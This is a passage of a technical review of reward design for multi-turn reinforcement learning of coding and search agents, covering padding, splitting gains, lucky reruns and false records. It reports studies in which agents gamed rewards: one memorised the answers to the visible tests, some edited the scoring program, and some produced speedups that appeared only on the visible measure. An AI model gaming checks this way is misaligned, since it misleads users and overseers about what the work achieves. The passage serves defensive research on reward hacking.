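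Training stayed stable when the bonus was 0.4 times the share of sub-agents that succeeded. This rule no longer rewards an agent just for using more sub-agents, but it still allows some padding. An agent whose only subtask failed would earn no bonus, but could raise it to 0.36 by adding nine trivial subtasks that succeed.

The simplest remedy is to drop the bonus for records. The designer can also require a minimum gain, such as 0.05, for each bonus. A total rise of 0.30 can then earn at most six bonuses, which limits the reward to 0.60. However, smaller improvements then earn no bonus, and they may be the only ones left on a nearly finished program.

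A penalty of 0.05 per turn would also make splitting pointless, since it would cancel the bonus for each extra turn. But an honest attempt that might gain 0.05 would then be worth making only if it had at least an even chance of success.

### Curves that reward splitting or holding back

Designers sometimes apply a curve to gains so that one large jump doesn't dominate training. For a gain of $g$, ReflexiCoder's reward uses $\tanh(g/0.1)$, which levels off near 1. The table shows the reward for a total gain of 0.30 under four rules.

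| Reward for a gain of $g$ | One gain of 0.30 | Three gains of 0.10 | Thirty gains of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $g + 0.05$ | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| $\tanh(g/0.1)$ | 0.995 | 2.28 | 2.99 |
| $g^2$ | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Under the tanh rule, splitting one large gain into three small ones more than doubles the reward. Splitting it further adds little, because the total reward can't exceed 3.

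ReflexiCoder's reward averages these values over the revisions instead of adding them. That term is 0.995 for one jump of 0.30 but only 0.76 for three steps of 0.10, so an agent gains nothing by splitting an improvement into smaller steps.

Squaring the gains encourages an agent to hoard improvements rather than split them. An agent that finds three improvements of 0.10 on different turns triples its reward by holding back the first two and submitting all three together. Hoarding can hurt the user, because the hidden improvements are lost if the episode ends early. It also deprives the agent of feedback on each change. Both hoarding and splitting are predictions from the formula.

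A minimum gain can also encourage agents to hoard improvements. If a gain must reach 0.05 to earn a bonus, two separate gains of 0.03 earn none, but a single gain of 0.06 earns one. The designer can avoid this by measuring from the last record that earned a bonus, so that small gains accumulate.

A neutral rule gives the same reward for a gain of $a+b$ as for a gain of $a$ followed by a gain of $b$. Among rules that never give less reward for a larger gain, only a fixed multiple of the gain is neutral. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) derives a similar result for agents that earn reward when new evidence changes their beliefs. With some measures of change, an agent can earn more from a series of small updates than from one complete answer, even though the small updates reveal less. Expected information gain, one of the measures the paper compares, avoids this problem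 because it adds up to the total reduction in uncertainty.

When rewards are linear in the gain, the large gains that are common early on can outweigh later ones in training. To reduce this effect, a designer can safely apply a curve, such as a logarithm, to the score and reward the improvement in the result. For example, if the reward is the drop in the natural logarithm of the running time, cutting a program from 100 seconds to 70 earns about 0.36, whether the agent does it in one step or three. However, this changes the objective, because going from 20 seconds to 10 now earns as much as going from 100 to 50.

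### Lucky evaluations

Even with linear gains, padding earns extra reward if the evaluator is noisy. Suppose a program's true score is 0.70, but timing errors make each measured score vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.02. The agent can submit the same program repeatedly and keep the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average record rises as follows.

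| Runs of the same program | Standard deviations above the true score | Average record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.750 |

A terminal reward for the best score has the same weakness.

This kind of luck is well documented in searches that keep the best-scoring candidate, but not in agents that learned to rerun their work. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. The researchers then tested the final version on 600 other questions. With 16 questions in the small set, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the 600. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

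The effect was clearest when the starting instructions were already good. In four planned runs with 16 questions, the measured gains averaged 12.5 points on a question-sorting task and 14.1 on a task about bank customers' queries. On the 600 questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second. A reward for gains over the running best would have counted all of the apparent improvement.

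The luck in these runs came from the choice of questions. Running the same instructions on the same questions again would give about the same score, so the models had to try different wordings to get lucky. With a noisy timer, an agent can get lucky by rerunning the same program.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that all three finalists from an evolutionary search scored lower when retested with fresh random seeds, but the finalists from a purely random search scored higher. Selecting lucky candidates can explain the falls but not the rises, and the paper notes that the new seeds may also have affected the scores.

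Several remedies reduce the reward for luck:

- **Averaging several runs.** *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that scores from single runs dropped by 5 to 7 percent when averaged over five runs, and recommends three to five runs per candidate. In the timer example, averaging five runs reduces the luck from ten submissions from 0.031 to 0.014, but it takes five times as many evaluations.
- **Using more test questions.** Hu and Tang's larger set greatly reduced the overstatement at sixteen times the evaluation cost. It also led to better instructions on the question-sorting task, but not on math problems.
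- **Requiring a convincing gain.** Hu and Tang tried accepting a rewrite only if it passed a statistical test. On the question-sorting task, this lowered the real gains of two models by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because the test rejected too many genuine improvements.
- **Evaluating the result afresh.** Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The typical error in the measured gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain.

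A designer can build the last remedy into a reward by giving the reward once, at the end, based on a fresh evaluation of the agent's best version. Rerunning a program then doesn't increase the reward on average, because the lucky score doesn't count. But the reward no longer shows which turns helped.

A charge for each evaluation discourages reruns but does not remove the incentive entirely. With a charge of 0.002 in the timer example, an agent that knows the odds reruns the program until it scores about 0.718, which takes five or six runs on average. Raising the charge to 0.008 reduces this to two runs, and another run can still be worth the charge after an unusually slow first timing. The higher charge also discourages real attempts with an expected gain below 0.008.

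*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) penalizes each attempt for the time it takes. It estimates how much reward the agent earns per second and subtracts that amount for every second of the attempt. Invalid attempts are penalized as if they had taken the maximum time, so failing quickly doesn't reduce the penalty. The estimate leaves out bonuses for reaching a target, because they would inflate the penalty per second. The penalty accounts for the time a slow evaluation takes, but it also discourages slow experiments that might lead to a large improvement.

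### Paying for each turn

Some rewards, such as TCPO's, give the agent credit for keeping a solution. Suppose an agent earns 1.00 for solving a task on its first turn, then 0.10 for each later turn on which the solution still works. If it has ten turns and can stop whenever it likes, it earns 1.00 by stopping after the first turn, or 1.90 by resubmitting the solution on the other nine.

The fixed number of turns in Liao and colleagues' training prevents this. The reward then favours solving the task early, because a solution on turn 1 is rewarded nine times and one on turn 9 only once. The drawback is that some training time is wasted on tasks that are already finished.

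The reward in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* also pays for an unchanged answer. Adding it up over $T$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - \tfrac12 s_{t-1}\right) = \tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t + \tfrac12\,(s_T - s_0).$$

The first part grows with every round that has a positive score. Four rounds at an unchanged score of 0.40 earn 0.80, as much as improving from 0.40 to a perfect score in one round. An agent that could choose its number of rounds would have a reason to add more. Both exploits are derived from the formulas, and a fixed number of turns prevents both. Another remedy is to give a single reward at the end if the solution still works, though this can't show which turn broke a solution that failed.

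Rewarding activity creates a similar incentive. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, such as a search, up to a total of 1. It then adds 1 for success or subtracts 1 for failure. The cap is meant to stop the agent from repeating meaningless calls, and it ensures that no failed episode scores higher than a successful one. But success after ten calls scores 2.0, compared with 1.2 after two, so the formula still rewards padding up to the tenth call.

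*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of a related exploit in a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting code. An agent could run the same test command several times and mislead the language model that judges whether it has met the requirement. The paper adds a penalty for consecutive repetition and for commands that do nothing. This penalty can only lower the reward, so the agent can't gain anything by exploiting it. But it may penalise an agent with a good reason to repeat a command, such as an unreliable test.

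### Averages and bonuses for speed

A designer might try to prevent padding by dividing the total gain by the number of turns, but this rewards stopping early. In the five-turn episode used throughout, the record was 0.40 after one turn and 0.70 after four. The average gain per turn would be 0.40 if the agent stopped after the first turn and 0.175 if it stopped after the fourth, so the agent would earn more by submitting the slower program.

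When a reward divides the total gain by the number of turns, another turn raises the reward only if its gain is larger than the average so far. First attempts often bring the largest gain, so stopping after one turn gives the highest reward on many tasks. ReflexiCoder's reward includes a milder version of this division, which may be one reason its model nearly always stopped after one revision.

Dividing by the maximum number of turns removes the incentive to stop early, because the divisor is the same for every episode. It also removes any reason to save turns.

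A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds can also lead to worse results. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find security weaknesses in test computers. The model received a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. One version of the reward added a bonus for success that shrank from nearly 1 to 0 over the 20 rounds allowed. Another added a bonus of up to 0.1 that shrank as the model and its tools took longer.

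The table gives the success rate on new test cases. The researchers checked each model every 100 training steps and selected its best checkpoint.

| Reward | Best checkpoint, within 5 rounds | Best checkpoint, within 20 rounds | After 1,000 steps, within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50 | 88 | 83 |
| Success and fewer rounds | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Success and less time | 67 | 90 | 87 |
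| Success, fewer rounds and less time | 63 | 87 | 79 |

The round bonus made the agent much faster at first. But by the end of training, success was 8 points lower with the bonus than without it, whether or not the reward also included the time bonus. Agents trained with the round bonus often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before they had evidence that those attacks would work. Normann and colleagues suggest that this shortcut transferred poorly to new cases, since success in training stayed high.

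The formula places a high value on speed. An agent that succeeds in 5 rounds 75 percent of the time earns 1.06 on average, while one that succeeds in 15 rounds 90 percent of the time earns 1.03. The time bonus was at most a tenth as large as the round bonus, so it could never make up for such a large drop in the success rate. The experiment doesn't show that measuring time is better than counting rounds, because the two bonuses differed in size as well as in kind. Measuring time does have one advantage, because an agent can lower its round count by packing several actions into one round but still has to wait for all of them.

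The 8-point drops are also uncertain, because each figure comes from only 100 test runs and each difference has a standard error of about 5 or 6 points. But the same drop appears in both comparisons, which makes a real effect more likely. Selecting an early checkpoint, as Normann and colleagues did, limits the damage but requires regular testing on new cases.

### Rewards for steps that don't predict success

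*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* tested per-turn rewards on an airline customer-service agent that looks up bookings, changes them and talks to a simulated customer. The first version of the reward gave 1.0 for exactly the right action, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for other changes to the database. It subtracted 0.1 for errors and 0.2 for duplicate calls. Four different lookups earned 1.2, so they were worth more than the right action.

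| Training | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Reward for the final outcome only | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| First version of the per-turn rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Calibrated per-turn rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

With per-turn rewards, the larger model scored 14 points lower than with the outcome reward, and the smaller model scored about 7 points lower. But the paper attributes about 70 percent of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate, which leaves about 4 points to the reward itself. It doesn't report that the agents padded their episodes with lookups, so padding remains a possibility that per-turn rewards create.

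To calibrate the rewards, the researchers measured how well each kind of step predicted success in 5,952 episodes. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed episodes, so the researchers cut their reward from 0.3 to 0. Other database changes were slightly more common in failures, so they set that reward to −0.1. An agent can't earn anything from extra lookups, although it still needs some to do its job.

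Calibration requires a list of correct actions for every task and a new analysis as the agent's behaviour changes. Its benefit over the outcome reward is also unclear, because the difference on the larger model was 1.5 points on 50 tasks with four trials each, and calibrated versions of the smaller model scored from 59.1 to 68.0 percent.

### Good behaviour with wrong answers

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching. The reward was a score based on how many words the answer shared with the correct one, plus a bonus for relying on the retrieved text, minus penalties for extra searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. The model received the bonus and avoided the penalties whether or not its answer was right.

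By around step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on test questions had fallen from about 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma describes the model as learning to search a lot and to make its answers look well supported by evidence. The reported figures support only the claim about evidence, since the model was making about one search per question. This exploit did not involve padding.

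The size of the fall is also uncertain. Verma chose early checkpoints using only about 36 questions per dataset. Two later tests of another version of the model, with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, a difference larger than the reported fall.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the bonus and penalties by a gate that depends on the answer's score, $F$:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

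Here $B$ is the weighted bonus minus the weighted penalties. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, so such an answer earns nothing for good behaviour. The gate is 0.31 for a score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

In one test, training without the gate did worse than training with it but didn't collapse. But the gate can leave the model with nothing to learn from if almost every answer is wrong. Verma recommends giving partial credit or training on worked examples first.

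*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a medical search agent. When the agent was rewarded for correct formatting regardless of its answer, its formatting score rose steadily while its correctness score fluctuated without improving. Rewarding formatting only when the answer was right made both scores rise. This on-off gate worked, so the smooth curve in Verma's formula isn't always necessary.

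In Verma's formula, however, the gate also removes the penalty for extra or repeated searches when the answer is completely wrong, so an agent that expects to fail can search as much as it likes without penalty. Applying the gate only to the bonus would keep the penalty in place, but it would also encourage the agent to give up sooner on hard questions.

Leaving searches unpenalized does seem to lead to padding. When Verma trained the model on the answer score alone, without the bonus or any penalties, it made many redundant searches without becoming more accurate, even though the reward gave no credit for searching. Verma concludes that a search penalty prevents this, but the run meant to test that by removing only the search penalty stopped early, at about step 250, so the evidence doesn't show that this penalty alone would stop padding.

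## What happens when a record is false?

A running best never falls, so an evaluator error that raises it lasts for the rest of the episode. Suppose an agent's score is the speedup of its program over the original, so the starting record is 1.0. On its second turn, the agent submits a version that is no faster than the original, but the evaluator measures a speedup of 3.0. The fastest version the agent can honestly write has a speedup of 1.8.

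| Turn | True speedup | Measured speedup | Gain over the running best | Gain if every measurement were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The agent earns no reward for two real improvements. It then hands in the version from turn 2, although it has one that is 1.8 times as fast as the original. If each turn carries a penalty, the agent does best to stop right after the error, because nothing it can write will beat 3.0. A rule that also penalizes falling short of the record, as COBALT's does, would reduce the agent's reward for the real improvements.

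Errors that make a version look worse than it is do little harm. If the evaluator had measured 1.0 for the version on turn 4, the agent could submit it again and be rewarded for the whole gain.

A terminal reward equal to the last score gives the agent 1.8 despite the error on turn 2, because only an error on the last turn can change that reward. If each evaluation has a 2 percent chance of producing a large false score, the last score of a ten-turn episode is false 2 percent of the time, while the running best is false about 18 percent of the time. Rewarding each turn for its own score limits the damage to one turn. If each turn is instead rewarded for the change from the previous score, the agent gains 1.8 on turn 2 and loses 1.5 on turn 3, so the error leaves the total unchanged at 0.8.

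These alternatives offer less protection if the agent can trigger the error at will, because it can do so on the last turn, or on every turn if each turn earns its own score. The running best rewards a repeated false score of 3.0 only once.

One false record can also affect how training treats honest episodes. Suppose GRPO compares the episode in the table with three honest ones that each gained 0.8. The mean is 1.1, so the false episode has an advantage of about 1.73 and each honest one has about −0.58. Training then makes the honest choices less likely, even though only the honest episodes produced useful programs.

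### How often measured gains aren't real

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could run a visible set of tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, which the instructions required.

On one task, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it submitted a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score. A genuine compiler would have needed to pass more than 97 percent of the visible tests to replace it.

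Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together, so a false record doesn't require cheating.

The benchmark also allows a rough comparison between keeping the best version and keeping the last. With OpenAI's Codex, the gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests was largest when the search kept the best version. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points whichever search method the researchers used. With OpenCode, keeping the best and keeping the last both did better on the hidden tests than a more elaborate tree search.

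Keeping the best version was therefore not consistently worse than keeping the last one, probably because the visible tests missed the same faults on every turn, so the last version could benefit as much as the best one. Keeping the best version is a particular disadvantage when scoring errors are occasional, which this benchmark wasn't designed to test.

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix, measured how often agents improved a visible score without improving the real result. It used 43 tasks from KernelBench, a set of problems that involve writing fast GPU kernels, and 10 from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation problems from programming contests. On KernelBench, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a complete model. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a few test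 cases, and the researchers scored its solution on the full set.

Three language models worked on each task for 100 steps, in five configurations with three trials each. The search used the visible scores to choose which versions to develop. The visible score improved but the real result didn't in 73.8 percent of the KernelBench runs and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench runs.

These percentages don't measure how often evaluations went wrong, because a kernel can be faster in isolation and still make no measurable difference to a whole model. If an operation takes up 1 percent of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5 percent faster, which timing noise could easily hide. The study would count that run as reward hacking if the measured training speed didn't rise. Even if the evaluation was correct, the record is misleading for a user who wants faster training.

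The problem grew with the length of the search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The gap may have widened because false records accumulated and hid real progress, or because agents found most of the real improvements early and had mostly false ones left to find.

In four of the five configurations, the model was asked to review its own work for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. The table shows how often the visible score improved without a real gain.

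| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| With a 10 percent chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With a 15 percent chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With a 20 percent chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new record | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Only a new record can change the running best, so reviewing every new record seems a natural defence. It cut the rate by about 19 points on KernelBench but raised it by about 21 on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, a 15 percent chance of review helped, while 10 and 20 percent didn't. There's no obvious reason for this, so some of the variation is probably luck. The reviews gave the model no new tests, which made it harder for the model to distinguish a real gain from a false one.

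### Research agents that rewrite themselves

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), from the same company, Weco AI, had a more encouraging result. It describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code, which surrounds a language model and decides, for example, which solution to work on next. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. It accepted a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions beat the best average score so far on data that the agent couldn't see.

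The researchers then tested some of these agents on kernel tasks not used in the selection, again comparing speed in isolation with speed in a complete model. The original agent improved only the visible measure in 55 percent of cases. This rate was 39 percent for the version accepted at step 47 and 32 percent for the one accepted at step 85. It was also 39 percent for an agent that people had developed over two years.

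The test had only 38 cases, so the fall from 55 to 32 percent is a difference of nine cases. The final agent beat the human-designed one by only three, which could easily be chance. The selection method could plausibly explain the fall. An agent that settles on false records submits solutions that do badly on unseen data, so the system rejects it. But Srikanth and colleagues didn't identify which rewrites were responsible.

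One rewrite shows how a defence against false records can fail. The final agent had a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, which penalized each leading solution according to its distance from the group's median. When the researchers replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. Such a penalty only helps if it lowers the false record below another solution's score. For example, suppose three solutions score 3.0, 1.8 and 1.7, and the penalty is half the distance from the median. The scores become 2.4, 1.8 and 1.65, so the agent still chooses the suspicious solution.

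The system that selects the agents has the same weakness because it also keeps a running best. Srikanth and colleagues warn that if noise leads the system to accept a bad rewrite, later rewrites will build on it, which can derail the search.

### Checking a score before rewarding it

Checking a result before rewarding it can exclude some false records from training. In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write and revise kernels over three turns. A correct kernel earned 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. An additional check tested whether the program actually ran a kernel of the required kind, and a submission that failed this check counted as incorrect and earned 0.

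To test the check, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it, then evaluated both versions with the check on. The version trained without it stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other improved for longer and reached a better result.

As a larger model trained on one part of KernelBench, the share of submissions that the researchers classified as hacking fell from about 20 percent to about 3 percent. On another part, the rate was 1.7 percent, compared with about 10 percent for AutoTriton, an earlier model trained for similar work. These figures leave out any kinds of hacking that the researchers couldn't detect.

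Liu and colleagues credited each turn with its own reward and all later ones, as Baronio and colleagues did with Kevin, but they did not discount the later rewards. When they set the discount factor to 0, first attempts became substantially worse. They attribute this to early versions no longer earning credit for the later ones they shape.

Crediting earlier turns in this way makes the check more important, because a false score also rewards the turns before it. Suppose the true speedups over three turns are 1.2, 1.0 and 1.8, but the evaluator measures 3.0 on the second turn. The error adds 2.0 to the credit of both the first and second turns and leaves the third unchanged. If the reward were instead the gain over the best result so far, the error would also remove the third turn's gain of 0.6.

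A check is useful only if the agent can't alter it. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents built on two small language models could edit the files in a machine-learning project, including the program that calculated the score. Their instructions didn't mention tampering, but the agents changed the scoring program in about half of the episodes. Calculating the score with a protected copy of the program removed the effect of these changes but increased the median running time by roughly 25 to 31 percent.

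### Limiting what a false score can earn

Designers can also limit the reward for a very high score, so that a false score has less influence on training. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels in episodes of up to 150 turns, with one reward at the end of each. They compared each kernel with two versions of the original program, one run in the ordinary way and one optimised by PyTorch's compiler.

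| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct, and more than 5 percent less running time than the ordinary version | 2 |
| Correct, and more than 5 percent less running time than both versions | 3 |

Dai and colleagues also trained a model whose reward was the raw speedup over the compiled version. Both models wrote correct kernels for almost every task, 98.8 percent with milestones and 96.8 percent with the raw reward. But 96.8 percent of the kernels were faster than the compiled version with milestones, compared with 60.4 percent with the raw reward. The average speedup was 2.11 with milestones and 1.25 with the raw reward.

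The milestones led to much faster kernels, which is surprising because they give no extra reward for going far beyond the 5 percent threshold. Dai and colleagues argue that raw speedups are noisy and depend heavily on how easy a task is to optimise. The milestones address both problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the influence of false scores. The researchers also protected the evaluator, tested every kernel on five random inputs and averaged repeated timings, which would have removed many errors under either reward.

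Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, used a capped speed reward to train a model to write kernels for AMD's processors. A submission earned 0.4 if it compiled and another 1.0 if it was correct. A correct kernel with a speedup $s$ of at least 1 also earned

$$r_{\text{speed}} = \min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\big).$$

This part reaches its maximum at a speedup of 4, to stop timing errors from dominating the reward. The AMD researchers report that the cap steadied the later stages of training, when noisy measurements sometimes showed speedups above 15, and that its exact value made little difference. They give no numbers for this result.

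The next table shows the rewards several rules would give for a real speedup of 1.8 and for two false speedups. It leaves out any separate reward for correctness and assumes that the milestones measure speedup over the faster of the two reference versions.

| Reward rule | Real speedup of 1.8 | False speedup of 3 | False speedup of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 1.8 | 3 | 15 |
| Speedup capped at 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |
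| Capped formula from *AMDKernelVault* | 0.27 | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| Milestones from *CUDA Agent* | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The caps help with the false speedup of 15 but not with a false speedup of 3, which is within the range they allow. They also don't make a false record expire. If a designer used any of these rules as the score and rewarded gains over the running best, a real speedup of 1.8 would still earn nothing after a false speedup of 3.

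An advantage of milestones is that once an agent has honestly reached the top one, a false score can only tie with it, so the false version earns nothing and doesn't replace the real one. If the false score comes first, however, the honest version earns nothing. The agent also has no reason to keep improving after it reaches the top milestone, which defeats the purpose of the reward.

### Removing a false record afterwards

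Some false scores will get past any check, but developers can still correct them before updating the model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company did this for coding tasks. Another language model, with access to the code and test results, examined a group of attempts at the same task together. If it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or outside answer, Xiaomi set that attempt's reward to 0 and recalculated the advantages for the whole group.

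The recalculation also affects the honest attempts. Suppose two of four attempts pass, one of them through cheating, and each pass earns 1 while each failure earns 0. Xiaomi's basic advantage is an attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward.

| Attempt | Advantage before the audit | Advantage after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pass by cheating | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Honest failure | −0.50 | −0.25 |
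| Honest failure | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training. The actual rate may have been higher, because this figure excludes cheating that the audits missed. The audits were also not the only reason the rate was low. Before training, Xiaomi had used an agent to search the tasks for exploits, fixing those it found and repeating the search until it found no more.

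Xiaomi's reward covers a whole attempt and doesn't use a running best. Applying the same idea to gains over the running best takes an extra step, because a false record also changes the rewards for later turns. In the four-turn example at the start of this section, setting only the false gain to 0 leaves gains of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Training has to remove the false score, rebuild the running best from the remaining scores and recalculate every later gain. This gives 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, the same gains as if the evaluator had made no mistake. None of the studies described here tested this correction.

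The correction fixes the training signal but can't change what the agent has already done. An agent that saw the false score of 3.0 may have stopped, so there are no later gains to restore. Or it may have built its next versions on the version that got the false score, so those need checking too.

It's therefore better to check each new record before telling the agent about it. This needn't take many checks, because most attempts don't set a record. If the scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the average number of records in $n$ attempts is

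$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n},$$

or about 3.6 for 20 attempts. An agent that improves steadily will set more. The check also has to use different evidence from the original evaluation. Timing a program again can expose a fluke, but running the same tests again won't expose a program that has stored the answers.

Such a check can be fairly strict, because wrongly rejecting a real record leaves the running best unchanged, and the agent can still earn the whole gain with a later version that passes. If the check accepts a false record, though, the agent may earn nothing more in that episode.

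Recalculating the gains does little to deter an agent from cheating. In the four-turn example, an agent with an undetected false record earns a total of 2.0. If an audit catches the false record and the gains are recalculated, the agent still earns 0.8 for its honest work, as much as an agent that reached the same speedup without cheating, so it loses only a turn by trying to cheat. Xiaomi instead sets the whole episode's reward to 0. With that penalty, cheating in this example would earn less on average than honest work if audits caught it more than 60 percent of the time. But the same penalty would be unfair to an agent whose false record came from a faulty timer, so the audit has to establish what caused the error as well as find it.
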